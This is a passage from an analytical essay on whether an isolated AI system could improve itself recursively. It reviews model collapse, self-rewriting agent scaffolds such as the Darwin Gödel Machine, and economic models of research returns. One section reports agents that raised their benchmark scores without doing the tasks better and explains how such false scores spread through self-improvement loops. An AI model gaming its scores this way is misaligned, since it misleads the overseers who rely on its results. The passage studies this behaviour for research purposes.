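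Even successful self-play can lead a model away from what people need. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that extended self-play without human language or human contact is unlikely to keep a model's language useful to people, even if the model started with ordinary human language. If programs only have to communicate with each other, the training does not reward them for keeping to standard English.

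### Model collapse

Models trained on the output of earlier models can get worse from one generation to the next, which is called model collapse. Song and colleagues cite two studies in which training on generated data made models worse, and a third in which a reliable verifier helped prevent this.

Rare facts can disappear by chance when a model learns only from its predecessor's output. Suppose that one document in every hundred mentions some rare fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 100 documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a successor trained only on those documents will not encounter the fact, and no later generation can recover it. Common material is much more likely to survive, so the output becomes more uniform over generations.

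If the original documents stay in every training set alongside the synthetic data, each new model is trained on the rare fact again, however many generations have passed. The fact could still become a tiny fraction of the training data as generated text accumulates, so the system would have to control the proportion of real to generated text. It could do all this without outside contact, as long as it had room to store the original data. Model collapse is therefore a good reason for a sealed system to keep its original data, but a weaker reason to think it could not learn at all.

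### What a closed system can learn

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind asks what a system needs to improve itself when it has no inputs or outputs. He imagines an observer outside the system who judges its performance but cannot pass those judgments back to it. He argues that an agent inside the system could master any desired capability if its feedback is informative and stays in line with what the observer wants, its experience covers enough of the tasks the observer cares about, and it has enough capacity and computing power.

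AlphaZero met all three conditions for board games. Schaul's example is a closed system that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. It contains a proof checker, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an agent that earns a point for each new proof. The agent can also choose intermediate results to prove, which it can then use in harder proofs. In principle, this process could eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis, although Schaul acknowledges that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback.

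Outside mathematics, feedback is the hardest condition to meet, because a closed system has no independent way to correct the feedback its agent learns from. Schaul thought in 2024 that no existing method of training language models provided good enough feedback. Predicting the next word is too far removed from what people want from a model, and human ratings require humans. A stored model that imitates those ratings could run in isolation, but the agent might learn to exploit that model's mistakes. He suggests training on many narrow "language games", each with its own reliable score, and dropping the games that turn out to do more harm than good. Scores for narrow games would be easier to design, but something inside the system would still have to choose the right games.

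A more basic objection is that a closed system cannot gain any information, so it cannot really learn. This objection is based on the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that no amount of processing can increase the information a dataset contains about its source. For example, no calculation inside a box sealed on Monday can reveal the result of a fair lottery drawn on Tuesday.

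The rules of chess, on the other hand, fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position, but nobody can find those moves just by reading the rules. AlphaZero had to play an enormous number of games to turn the rules into skill. It gained no information about chess in the theorem's sense, but it became able to beat Stockfish. The objection is mistaken because having information is different from being able to use it. A sealed system can discover proofs, faster programs and better strategies by computation, since these follow from information it already has.

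It cannot do the same for facts about the world that it never observed and cannot infer. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it. A model at that stage could benefit from checking its own guesses, but a model with too little exposure to a fact could neither state nor recognise it. Recent commercial models showed the same pattern with share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, and had the most trouble with lottery numbers, which people seldom write about.

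Facts can also change after a system is isolated. When Davidson and colleagues replaced one of their invented facts with another, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. An isolated system would be worse off, because it would not receive the new answer.

A sealed system could learn much of what an AI researcher needs to know through computation alone. For example, it could test whether a new training method works on a particular set of data by running the method on its own chips. It could not settle in the same way whether people would find the resulting model useful, because that depends on the world outside.

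### The dispute over data as a bottleneck

Past progress might help show how far such a system could improve by finding better algorithms for the data it already has, if researchers could separate the contribution of algorithms from that of data. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) examined more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly five to 14 months. But they say their method can't separate better algorithms from better data.

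In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge says he thinks much of the progress in AI comes from better data. He points out that Qwen3, a 2025 model, has almost the same architecture and training set-up as the much weaker Llama 2 from 2023. He attributes most of the difference to larger datasets that target the skills people want, including synthetic problems and examples that companies pay experts to write. Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new designs on old and new data to see which change matters more.

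*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment of this kind, using openly published methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7. This supports Millidge, but the experiment used far less compute than companies spend on their leading models. Small models may benefit more from carefully chosen data because they have less room to store what they learn. The experiment also misses a main purpose of new architectures, which is to make very large training runs possible. It did not test synthetic data or the later stages of training, which have produced many of the recent gains.

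Millidge disagrees with Ho and colleagues less than the labels suggest. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text, over a decade that included the arrival of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Millidge is mainly concerned with the few years before 2025 and with performance on useful tasks, where well-targeted data should help more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers a third explanation, attributing 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design to the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives weight to both data and scale, but expresses doubt that either fully accounts for the speed of progress.

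An isolated system could make only some of this progress in data. Most of the datasets in the small experiment are selections from the same collection of web pages, made with better filters. Such a system could keep improving its filters if it had enough stored pages, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has noted that automated researchers could test many such improvements by experiment. But filtering a fixed collection can yield only limited gains. Much of the progress that Millidge describes depends on paying people for knowledge that isn't in the collection, which isolation would rule out.

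Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports the same disagreement over how AI would learn skills outside code and mathematics. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that AI research itself depends on unwritten expertise and on studies nobody has done yet. Collecting that knowledge could stretch an intelligence explosion over several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, says a shortage of experts limits how fast it can build good ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need vast numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. Synthetic data may not be an adequate substitute, since a model that doesn't understand a messy real situation can't imitate it realistically.

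Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, expects AI researchers to find a much more efficient way of learning. He argues that people show this is possible, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. A system with such a method could learn many new skills mostly from digital practice. This is a serious reply to Patel, whose estimate assumes that models will keep needing far more examples than people do. But nobody has yet demonstrated such a method in AI, and Millidge takes models' current reliance on expert examples as a sign that they still lack one.

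AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on data, and Davidson also expects the market to overcome data shortages, but that would not help a sealed system. Even in his more optimistic scenario, developers would need a small sample of real tasks to confirm that skills learned in digital practice carry over to the outside world.

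## Programs that rewrite their own code in a sandbox

Small programs that improve by rewriting themselves already exist. Researchers run them in sandboxes, which makes them the closest real equivalent to the isolated system in the thought experiment. Most rewrite only the agent scaffold, while the language model inside it is frozen, meaning its parameters don't change during the experiment.

### The Gödel machine

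Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its code, what is known about its environment, and a formula for success that accounts for the computing resources used. While the problem solver works, the proof searcher looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now would bring more success than leaving the program unchanged. When it finds both, the program makes the switch, which may replace the proof searcher too.

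If the machine leaves its program alone, it can keep searching and may find a better rewrite later, so the proof also has to show that rewriting now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber could therefore prove that every rewrite the machine makes is the best one available, given its axioms and its formula for success.

The demand for proof is also why the machine has remained theoretical. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine cannot make any improvement whose value is one of them. In practice, a machine with limited time and memory also cannot use an improvement if the proof is too long to find. A proof should be easy when a change doubles the speed of a subroutine and installing it takes almost no time or memory, but few changes to a modern AI system are like that. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu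 and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for a coding agent, which may help or confuse the agent depending on how its model was trained. To prove which, the machine would have to deduce how a model with billions of parameters will behave on tasks it has not seen.

Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's value exists, people cannot do much either. This is unconvincing, because programmers improve software all the time without first proving that their changes will help. They make a change, run the program and see whether it works better.

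### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues did the same, replacing the proof with a test. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, which at first holds one simple agent with two tools, a command line and a file editor. It then repeats five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
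3. The parent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The resulting child attempts 10 coding tasks, then more if it does well.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few children. If a is the share of tasks an agent solves and n is the number of its working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

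1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20%. The system therefore keeps returning to weaker agents, in case one of them produces better descendants. In the main run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

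That run lasted 80 iterations, took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On SWE-bench, where agents repair faults in real open-source software, the score rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from changes that a human engineer might make. For example, the agents learned to edit a few lines of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

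Two comparison runs help show how much of the gain came from recursion. In the first, the original agent made every edit, so improved agents never did the editing, and the SWE-bench score reached 39%. In the second, the system had no archive and always edited the latest working agent, and the score reached only 23%. Judging by the first run, 19 of the 30 points gained needed no recursion, and recursion added the other 11. The agents did seem to become better editors, since 51% of the children in the full system could still edit code, compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing. However, each comparison run cost only about $10,000, less than the full run, so some of the 11 points may have come from the extra spending.

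The gains tapered off early without recursion and lasted longer with it, but Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a run of more than 80 iterations would have gone further. They also tried the finished scaffolds with other models. A later Claude model solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one. The scaffold from the Polyglot run raised other models' scores by little more than one point.

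### Later self-editing agents

An agent that scores well does not always produce descendants that score well. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a 2025 successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates an agent's potential from the performance of all its descendants. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept this method and gave the agent more evidence for each edit. Before changing its code, the agent can compare its attempts at two different tasks, or its own failure with another agent's attempt at the same task.

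This experiment was about as isolated as any so far. The agents ran in containers with no network access, on a frozen open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and each design was limited to 200 evaluations and 24 edits. On a subset of Polyglot, the Huxley design raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9% and the Mendel design raised it to 93.2%, in under two days on eight H100 chips. On SWE-bench, both started at 68.3%, and Huxley reached 73.3% and Mendel 78.3%. That test had only 60 tasks, so the two designs finished just three tasks apart. The Polyglot result is much stronger. The Mendel scaffold evolved on Polyglot also did better on two benchmarks that were not used to evolve it, which suggests that its gains were not all specific to Polyglot.

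The Darwin design has another fixed part, a human-written procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agents rewrite this procedure as well. This made little difference on coding, where the score on the Polyglot training tasks rose from 14% to 34%, compared with 38% for the original design. It mattered more when the agents had to predict whether conferences had accepted or rejected research papers. The median score on that task rose from 0% to 71%, but stayed at zero when the researchers froze the initial procedure. Part of the gain came from fixing a formatting error, since the first agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format. A version of the Darwin design that people had adapted to the task by hand reached 59%, which was not a statistically significant difference from 71%.

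The improved procedures also worked for grading olympiad mathematics, which the agents had not practised. This is perhaps the best evidence so far that a system can get better at improving itself as well as at its tasks. But people still chose the tasks and fixed the scoring, and in the main experiments they also fixed the rule for selecting parent agents. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

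### AlphaEvolve and Karpathy's loop

Other systems apply the same cycle of editing and testing to programs other than themselves. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs that might solve a given problem. Language models alter the better ones, an evaluator scores the results, and the best go on to the next round. The user typically provides the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which used the system to find new mathematical constructions.

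In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had cut the training time of its Gemini models by about 1%. Language models thus helped speed up the training of language models, but halving the training time would take about 69 successive cuts of 1%, and each would have to remove a different inefficiency. AlphaEvolve also requires a good deal of work from its users. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and goals would guide the system to valid solutions.

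In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy published a much smaller system called "autoresearch". An AI agent changes the script that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and checks how well the model predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the change if the result is better and otherwise restores the old script. VentureBeat reports that in one overnight run the agent carried out 126 experiments and reduced the prediction error by about 3%, from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte.

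Karpathy then left the agent running for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The larger model was still fairly small (Fortune, 2026). The result is impressive for two days of unattended work, especially as the agent had not tested the changes on the larger model. But the agent was improving a model that was far weaker than the one it ran on and could not take over as the researcher, however much it improved.

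In all these systems, the model that edited the code stayed frozen. The systems differed in what else could change and in how much they improved.

| | What could change | Who supplied the score | Did the gains continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own scaffold | The makers of public coding tests | For most of 80 iterations; a longer run is untested |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Its own scaffold | The makers of public coding tests | Over 24 edits, with little room left on Polyglot |
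| Hyperagents | Its own scaffold and its procedure for improving it | Public tests, past decisions by reviewers and a robot simulator | Over 80 to 100 iterations; acceleration not shown |
| AlphaEvolve | A program that the user chooses | The user, who writes the evaluator | About 1% off Gemini's training time |
| Karpathy's loop | One training script | Karpathy, who chose one measure | About 20 useful changes in two days |

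### Why a better scaffold is not enough

A scaffold controls what the model sees, which tools it has and how many attempts it makes. If a model fails because it keeps replacing whole files by mistake, a better editing tool permanently fixes the problem. If it finds the right repair only once in 50 attempts, the scaffold can run many attempts and test each one. But some tasks need an idea that the model never produces, regardless of its instructions or the number of attempts. As the scaffold improves, the avoidable failures disappear, but these tasks remain unsolved.

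Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argues that an agent built on a frozen model will eventually reach a ceiling, although the set of tasks it can solve may grow for some time first. Running several agents and picking the best answer does not raise the ceiling, because the group can only reach the level of its best member sooner. On one public coding benchmark, the gain from each extra round of revision shrank towards zero. This fits the argument but does not prove it, since the tasks still unsolved in later rounds were also the hardest. Bobadilla-Suarez proposes an experiment that would test the argument directly, but has not run it.

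An agent's gains from rewriting its scaffold are limited by the code its frozen model can write. A scaffold is ordinary code and can express any computation, so in principle an agent could write one that solves problems its model cannot, or even one that trains a better model. But the frozen model has to write that code, and it is no better at editing its scaffold than at working on any other program.

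*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a practitioner's overview of the field, collects several results consistent with this. One team examined thousands of failed attempts by agents and found that faulty reasoning was the smallest category. Most failures came from badly formed commands, outdated assumptions about a tool or cluttered memory, all of which a scaffold can fix. Another team evolved scaffolds for three families of models and found the largest gains where the original model was weakest. A strong model has fewer avoidable failures, so a better scaffold improves it less.

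To remove the ceiling, the system would have to change the model as well. According to the same overview, a 2026 system called SIA can choose at each step between rewriting its scaffold and training its model's parameters. On a task of classifying Chinese legal texts, its score stopped rising at 50% when it changed only the scaffold, and training the model raised the score to 70%. SIA was scored on the same tasks it had practised on, so some of the gain may not carry over to new cases.

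Zhang and colleagues considered letting the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite the code that trains its own model, but left this for future work because training such models takes so much computing power. AlphaEvolve and Karpathy's agent do work on training code, but neither experiment used an improved model for the next round of editing. A system that did this could get past the limits of its first model. It would then need the chips, the data and a reliable way to judge results, all of which a scaffold experiment gets from outside.

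### Higher scores without better work

A self-improving program keeps whatever raises its score, and some agents have raised their scores without doing the task any better. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports such cases in two 2026 tests, PostTrainBench and the Meta-Agent Challenge, in which agents had to train a model or build another agent, and says stronger models do this more often and in subtler ways. It also reports some cases in the logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and saw no sign that their agents had fitted themselves to particular hidden tests.

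A false score does more harm in a loop than in a single test, because it affects what the system does next as well as misleading whoever reads the result. The Darwin design relies on higher-scoring agents being better at improving themselves. Suppose that one of its agents can solve 30% of its tasks but has found a way to score 80%. The formula for choosing parents then gives it a weight of 0.95 instead of 0.12, which makes it about eight times as likely to reproduce as it should be. Its children inherit the trick with the rest of its code. The scores in the archive go up, but the agents are no better at programming and so no better at making the next edit.

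False scores probably do not explain most of the gains described above. The Darwin agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, although it had not evolved on that benchmark. A trick that worked on one benchmark would probably not have helped on the other.

Such checks are harder to maintain when nobody supervises the loop. A sealed system could set some tests aside, but once it used them to choose between agents, it would start to favour agents that happened to suit those tests, and it would eventually run out of unused tests. People running a sandboxed experiment can write new tests, read the logs and discard an agent whose score looks wrong. Zhang and colleagues recorded every change so that people could trace a fault to the edit that introduced it.

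## Diminishing returns to research effort

A system that could retrain its own model as well as edit its scaffold would start each round with better AI researchers, or more of them. But each round also uses up some of the easiest improvements, so the remaining ones are harder to find. Progress speeds up only if the system's research capacity grows faster than this difficulty.

### The Jones law

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a growth law that describes this race. He used it to explain the productivity of whole economies, and others have since applied it to particular technologies. For AI, leaving out a constant that sets the units, it is

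rate of improvement = L^λ × A^(1−β).

The percentage growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, is proportional to L^λ / A^β, where L is research labour.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a month. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because many of them are trying the same things. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a team of fixed size raises efficiency by the same percentage every month. If β is 0.7, each doubling of efficiency cuts the team's monthly percentage gain by about 38%.

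With a fixed team and a positive β, progress must slow down. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. In Ord's formula, L = C × A, doubling the efficiency of the AI doubles the research labour. L then grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to

A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β).

The growth rate rises with efficiency, A, only if λ > β, or equivalently λ/β > 1. When efficiency doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take the times shown below.

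| Who does the research | λ | β | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human team of fixed size | 0.5 | 0.7 | 6, 9.7, 15.8, 25.7 |
| AI on fixed chips | 0.5 | 0.7 | 6, 6.9, 7.9, 9.1 |
| AI on fixed chips | 0.7 | 0.5 | 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 |

In the second row, AI researchers do much better than the fixed human team, but progress still slows. Ideas get harder to find in the third row too, yet progress accelerates because the extra labour more than makes up for it. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, would take about ten years in the second row and just under three in the third. If the trend in the third row continued, efficiency would become infinite after about 46 months, so something in the formula would have to change before then.

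The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research effort. When effort grows at a steady rate, the ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. It is about 0.7 in the second row and 1.4 in the third.

Progress could be fast at first even with a ratio below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a case in which AI takes over all AI research, the first doubling takes one month and the ratio is 0.7. Assuming no duplicated effort, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but AI software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. With a ratio of 3, the doublings after the first would take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days. The starting speed therefore matters a great deal in the first year, even if the ratio determines whether the acceleration lasts.

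### Estimates from past research

Researchers can estimate λ/β from human research by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the paper shows that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a stable rate.

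For the whole US economy, Bloom's team estimated the returns to research effort at about 0.32, so effort must grow almost ninefold for productivity to double. They measured effort by dividing investment in intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers. Between 1948 and 2014, this measure grew by 5.15% a year and productivity by 1.41%.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalysed these figures and found a similar ratio, about 0.25, but much weaker evidence than the figures suggest. Effort and productivity rose so closely together that the 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The data could not rule out that this measure of research effort has no effect on productivity. The low estimate for the US economy therefore depends on assuming that the measure captures the research that matters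 for productivity.

Software is a closer comparison with AI. Erdil and colleagues had the best data for Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero beat. They converted 255 measurements of its playing strength into gains in efficiency, and measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. For each of four other fields, they had a single figure for the average rate of progress, and measured effort by the number of people who wrote relevant papers.

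| Field | Period | Returns to research effort | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | 0.8 | Standard error of 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (from trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

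The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals, and three of them include 1. The Stockfish estimate is below 1, but the true value could be above 1. Only the logic programs are clearly above 1, and their rate of progress is the least certain. It is based on a remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

These intervals also leave out much of the uncertainty. One figure per field is too little to test whether the Jones law fits that field, and counting authors misses the growth in computing power available for experiments. The choice of method alone can move an estimate across the threshold. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so dividing the first by the second gives returns of 2.4. The full statistical model gives 0.8, because dividing assumes a steady pattern of growth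 that Stockfish did not follow.

Other forecasts depend on these numbers. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a default of 1.25 for software, based on work by Erdil and colleagues. It allows about a tenfold range of uncertainty in the exponent for how fast ideas get harder to find.

For AI itself, Forethought starts from the computer-vision estimate of 1.4 and adjusts it upwards. Gains from better training methods multiply with gains from better scaffolds and faster ways of running a model, which might double the returns. Improvements also give models new abilities as well as reducing the compute needed for old ones, which might double the returns again. Forethought's best guess is between 1 and 4, but neither doubling is based on measurement. The starting estimate is also for training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers that a set of chips can run depends on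 how efficiently the chips run them.

Forethought then lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a system with fixed hardware. In the past, computing power kept growing, so researchers could look for easy improvements at scales nobody had tried before. A system with fixed chips would keep searching at the same scale and might run out of easy improvements sooner. It might also lack the chips to test its ideas, depending on how well clever researchers can substitute for experiments. This lower range is the relevant one for a sealed system, and 1 is its midpoint in proportional terms.

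More recent figures for language models don't settle the question either. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold, for the first stage of training at small scale, to tenfold for the whole process. They also cite estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff gives returns of 0.4 to 3.3. If research effort instead grew as fast as the stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, the same calculation gives 0.3 to 1.9. This simple method went wrong for Stockfish, so even these ranges may be too narrow. They still show that the answer depends heavily on how much of past progress is credited to people and how much to chips.

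### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad is willing to suppose that AI will approach human intelligence. He argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect it to then keep improving at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than people.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The first fish are easy to catch, but the rest are warier and live deeper, so the time between catches grows. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because this fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents". He accepts that progress may be quick for a while, but over many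 cycles even a small decline in research productivity would compound into a large one.

Thorstad rejects an argument that Chalmers gives for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers points out that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to an enormous difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when hardly anyone had tried the easy ideas, so it is not evidence about the returns after many rounds of improvement. As an example of extrapolation going wrong, he cites a well-known 1960 model that extended the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026.

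Thorstad also criticizes a model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI doubles its intelligence in 7.5 months, multiplies it a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinite intelligence at 18 months. The model assumes that constant effort would double the system's capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. This sets β to zero in the Jones law, meaning that ideas never get harder to find. Thorstad points out that past effort was far from constant. Drawing on Bloom's team, he reports that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up its rate of progress only by spending vastly more on research.

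Thorstad is right about Bostrom's assumption, but the semiconductor figures support his wider conclusion less well than they seem to. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they went through about 21 doublings in that period, while an eighteenfold rise in research effort is just over four doublings. Returns to research effort were therefore about 5, far above the threshold of 1. An earlier analysis cited by Forethought roughly agrees, putting returns at about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips, though Forethought warns that both may be too high. Ideas were getting much harder to find, but not nearly as fast as chips were improving. If each doubling in chip capacity had also doubled the labour available to design chips, progress would have accelerated.

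The best reply to the fishing argument is that diminishing returns are compatible with acceleration if the number of researchers grows quickly enough. Several models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns, which shows that returns have to decline steeply to prevent an explosion. Thorstad mentions these models but treats their inclusion of diminishing returns as a concession.

He also makes a separate argument that the reply does not address. Over the past 50 years, the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in performance. If intelligence grows this slowly compared with computing power, doubling efficiency might produce a successor hardly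 any better at research.

Under the Jones law, a successor need not be more intelligent to contribute more research labour. If it is twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies, which doubles the labour under the law. This assumes that many researchers of the same ability can keep finding what a cleverer one would find, which is doubtful when the copies all think alike.

Both sides agree that growth must end. Forethought expects returns to fall to zero as software approaches the best that fixed hardware allows, but sees no good reason why this limit should be only slightly above the first AI systems that can do all AI research. People are unlikely to be the most intelligent beings possible, and such systems will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses before adulthood. A large gain is therefore possible, but this doesn't show that returns would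 stay above 1 for most of the way. Thorstad could still reasonably ask for evidence of that, and no existing estimate provides it.

### A fast component inside a slow system

Returns can also change because AI improves some parts of the training process much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then slows.

Returns may diminish because a component is already close to its performance limit. Suppose that the code for training and running models achieves 50% of the chips' maximum performance. Agents make the code faster, so the same chips can run more agents, which find further improvements. The code can only double in efficiency, however many agents work on it and however clever they are, so these gains must end even if they look at first like the start of an explosion. An observer who measured the returns halfway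 through would overestimate how long the growth could continue.

Improving one part of AI training can stop producing meaningful overall gains, even if that part can be improved without limit. If training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only the second, making that process ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.8. Making it a hundred times as efficient raises the factor to only 1.98, because the first process now uses almost all the computing power. A further 1% improvement in the second process then raises overall efficiency by only 0.01%, compared with about 0.5% at the start. The rapid gains end unless AI also learns to improve the first process. Thorstad similarly notes that if researchers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the rest, the whole algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast.

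Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will help most where verifying results takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster, and less where it takes many, such as designing new model architectures. Anthropic's regular test, in which Claude speeds up the code that trains a small model, involves the first kind of work. Large gains on such a test are real, but they may come from a part of AI development with limited room for improvement.

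Some components have much more room to improve than others. Code that starts at half its possible performance can at most double in speed, so that kind of gain alone could not have produced the 700-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency between 2019 and 2026. Some algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. A sealed system could therefore improve in several spurts, moving to a new component each time it exhausted the gains from the last. For growth to keep accelerating, the system would have to find new components at least as fast as it used up the old ones.

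### Apple-picking

The Jones law treats labour as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) drop this assumption in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks all the apples within its reach and leaves the higher ones for people. A second robot of the same height would clear the low branches sooner, but it could not reach any of the higher apples.

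The model helps explain why one agent may do as well as one person while two agents do worse than two people. The first agent makes most of the improvements that an agent of its kind can find, so the second has little left to do. Cunningham and Shetty estimate, on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, that agents in March 2026 could make about as much progress on a typical optimisation problem as a month of professional work would. After that, the agents stopped making progress and needed a stronger AI model or a better scaffold to go further.

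An agent's success depends on who has already worked on the problem. Code that only people have optimised still has many easy improvements left, because people find easy and hard ones alike without exhausting the easy ones first. An agent can make rapid progress on such code, but it will find much less to improve if another agent has already worked on it. Karpathy's two-day run, in which an agent found about 20 useful changes in a training script, is consistent with this. On this account, a third and fourth day with the same agent would have produced far fewer, although the published results do not test this.

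In the apple-picking model, an agent that does a month's work in two days may never produce the rest of a year's work, because the month's work is a one-time gain. People can therefore easily misread an early success by assuming that the agent will do a year's work in 24 days.

A sealed system's prospects are also worse than the Jones law suggests. Better algorithms let it run more copies of itself, but in the apple-picking model these copies are robots of the same height, so they add little once the easy improvements are gone. The system therefore has to use its efficiency gains to build a more capable successor.

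A more capable successor can find improvements that its predecessor could not, which brings another one-time gain. Suppose the first model raises efficiency by 20% before it runs out of improvements, and each successor adds half as large a percentage as the one before it. The gains would then be 20%, 10%, 5% and so on, and total efficiency would never rise by more than about 46%, however many generations followed. If each successor also added 20%, efficiency would grow by a steady percentage per generation. Growth would accelerate only if the percentage gains got bigger or the generations got shorter.

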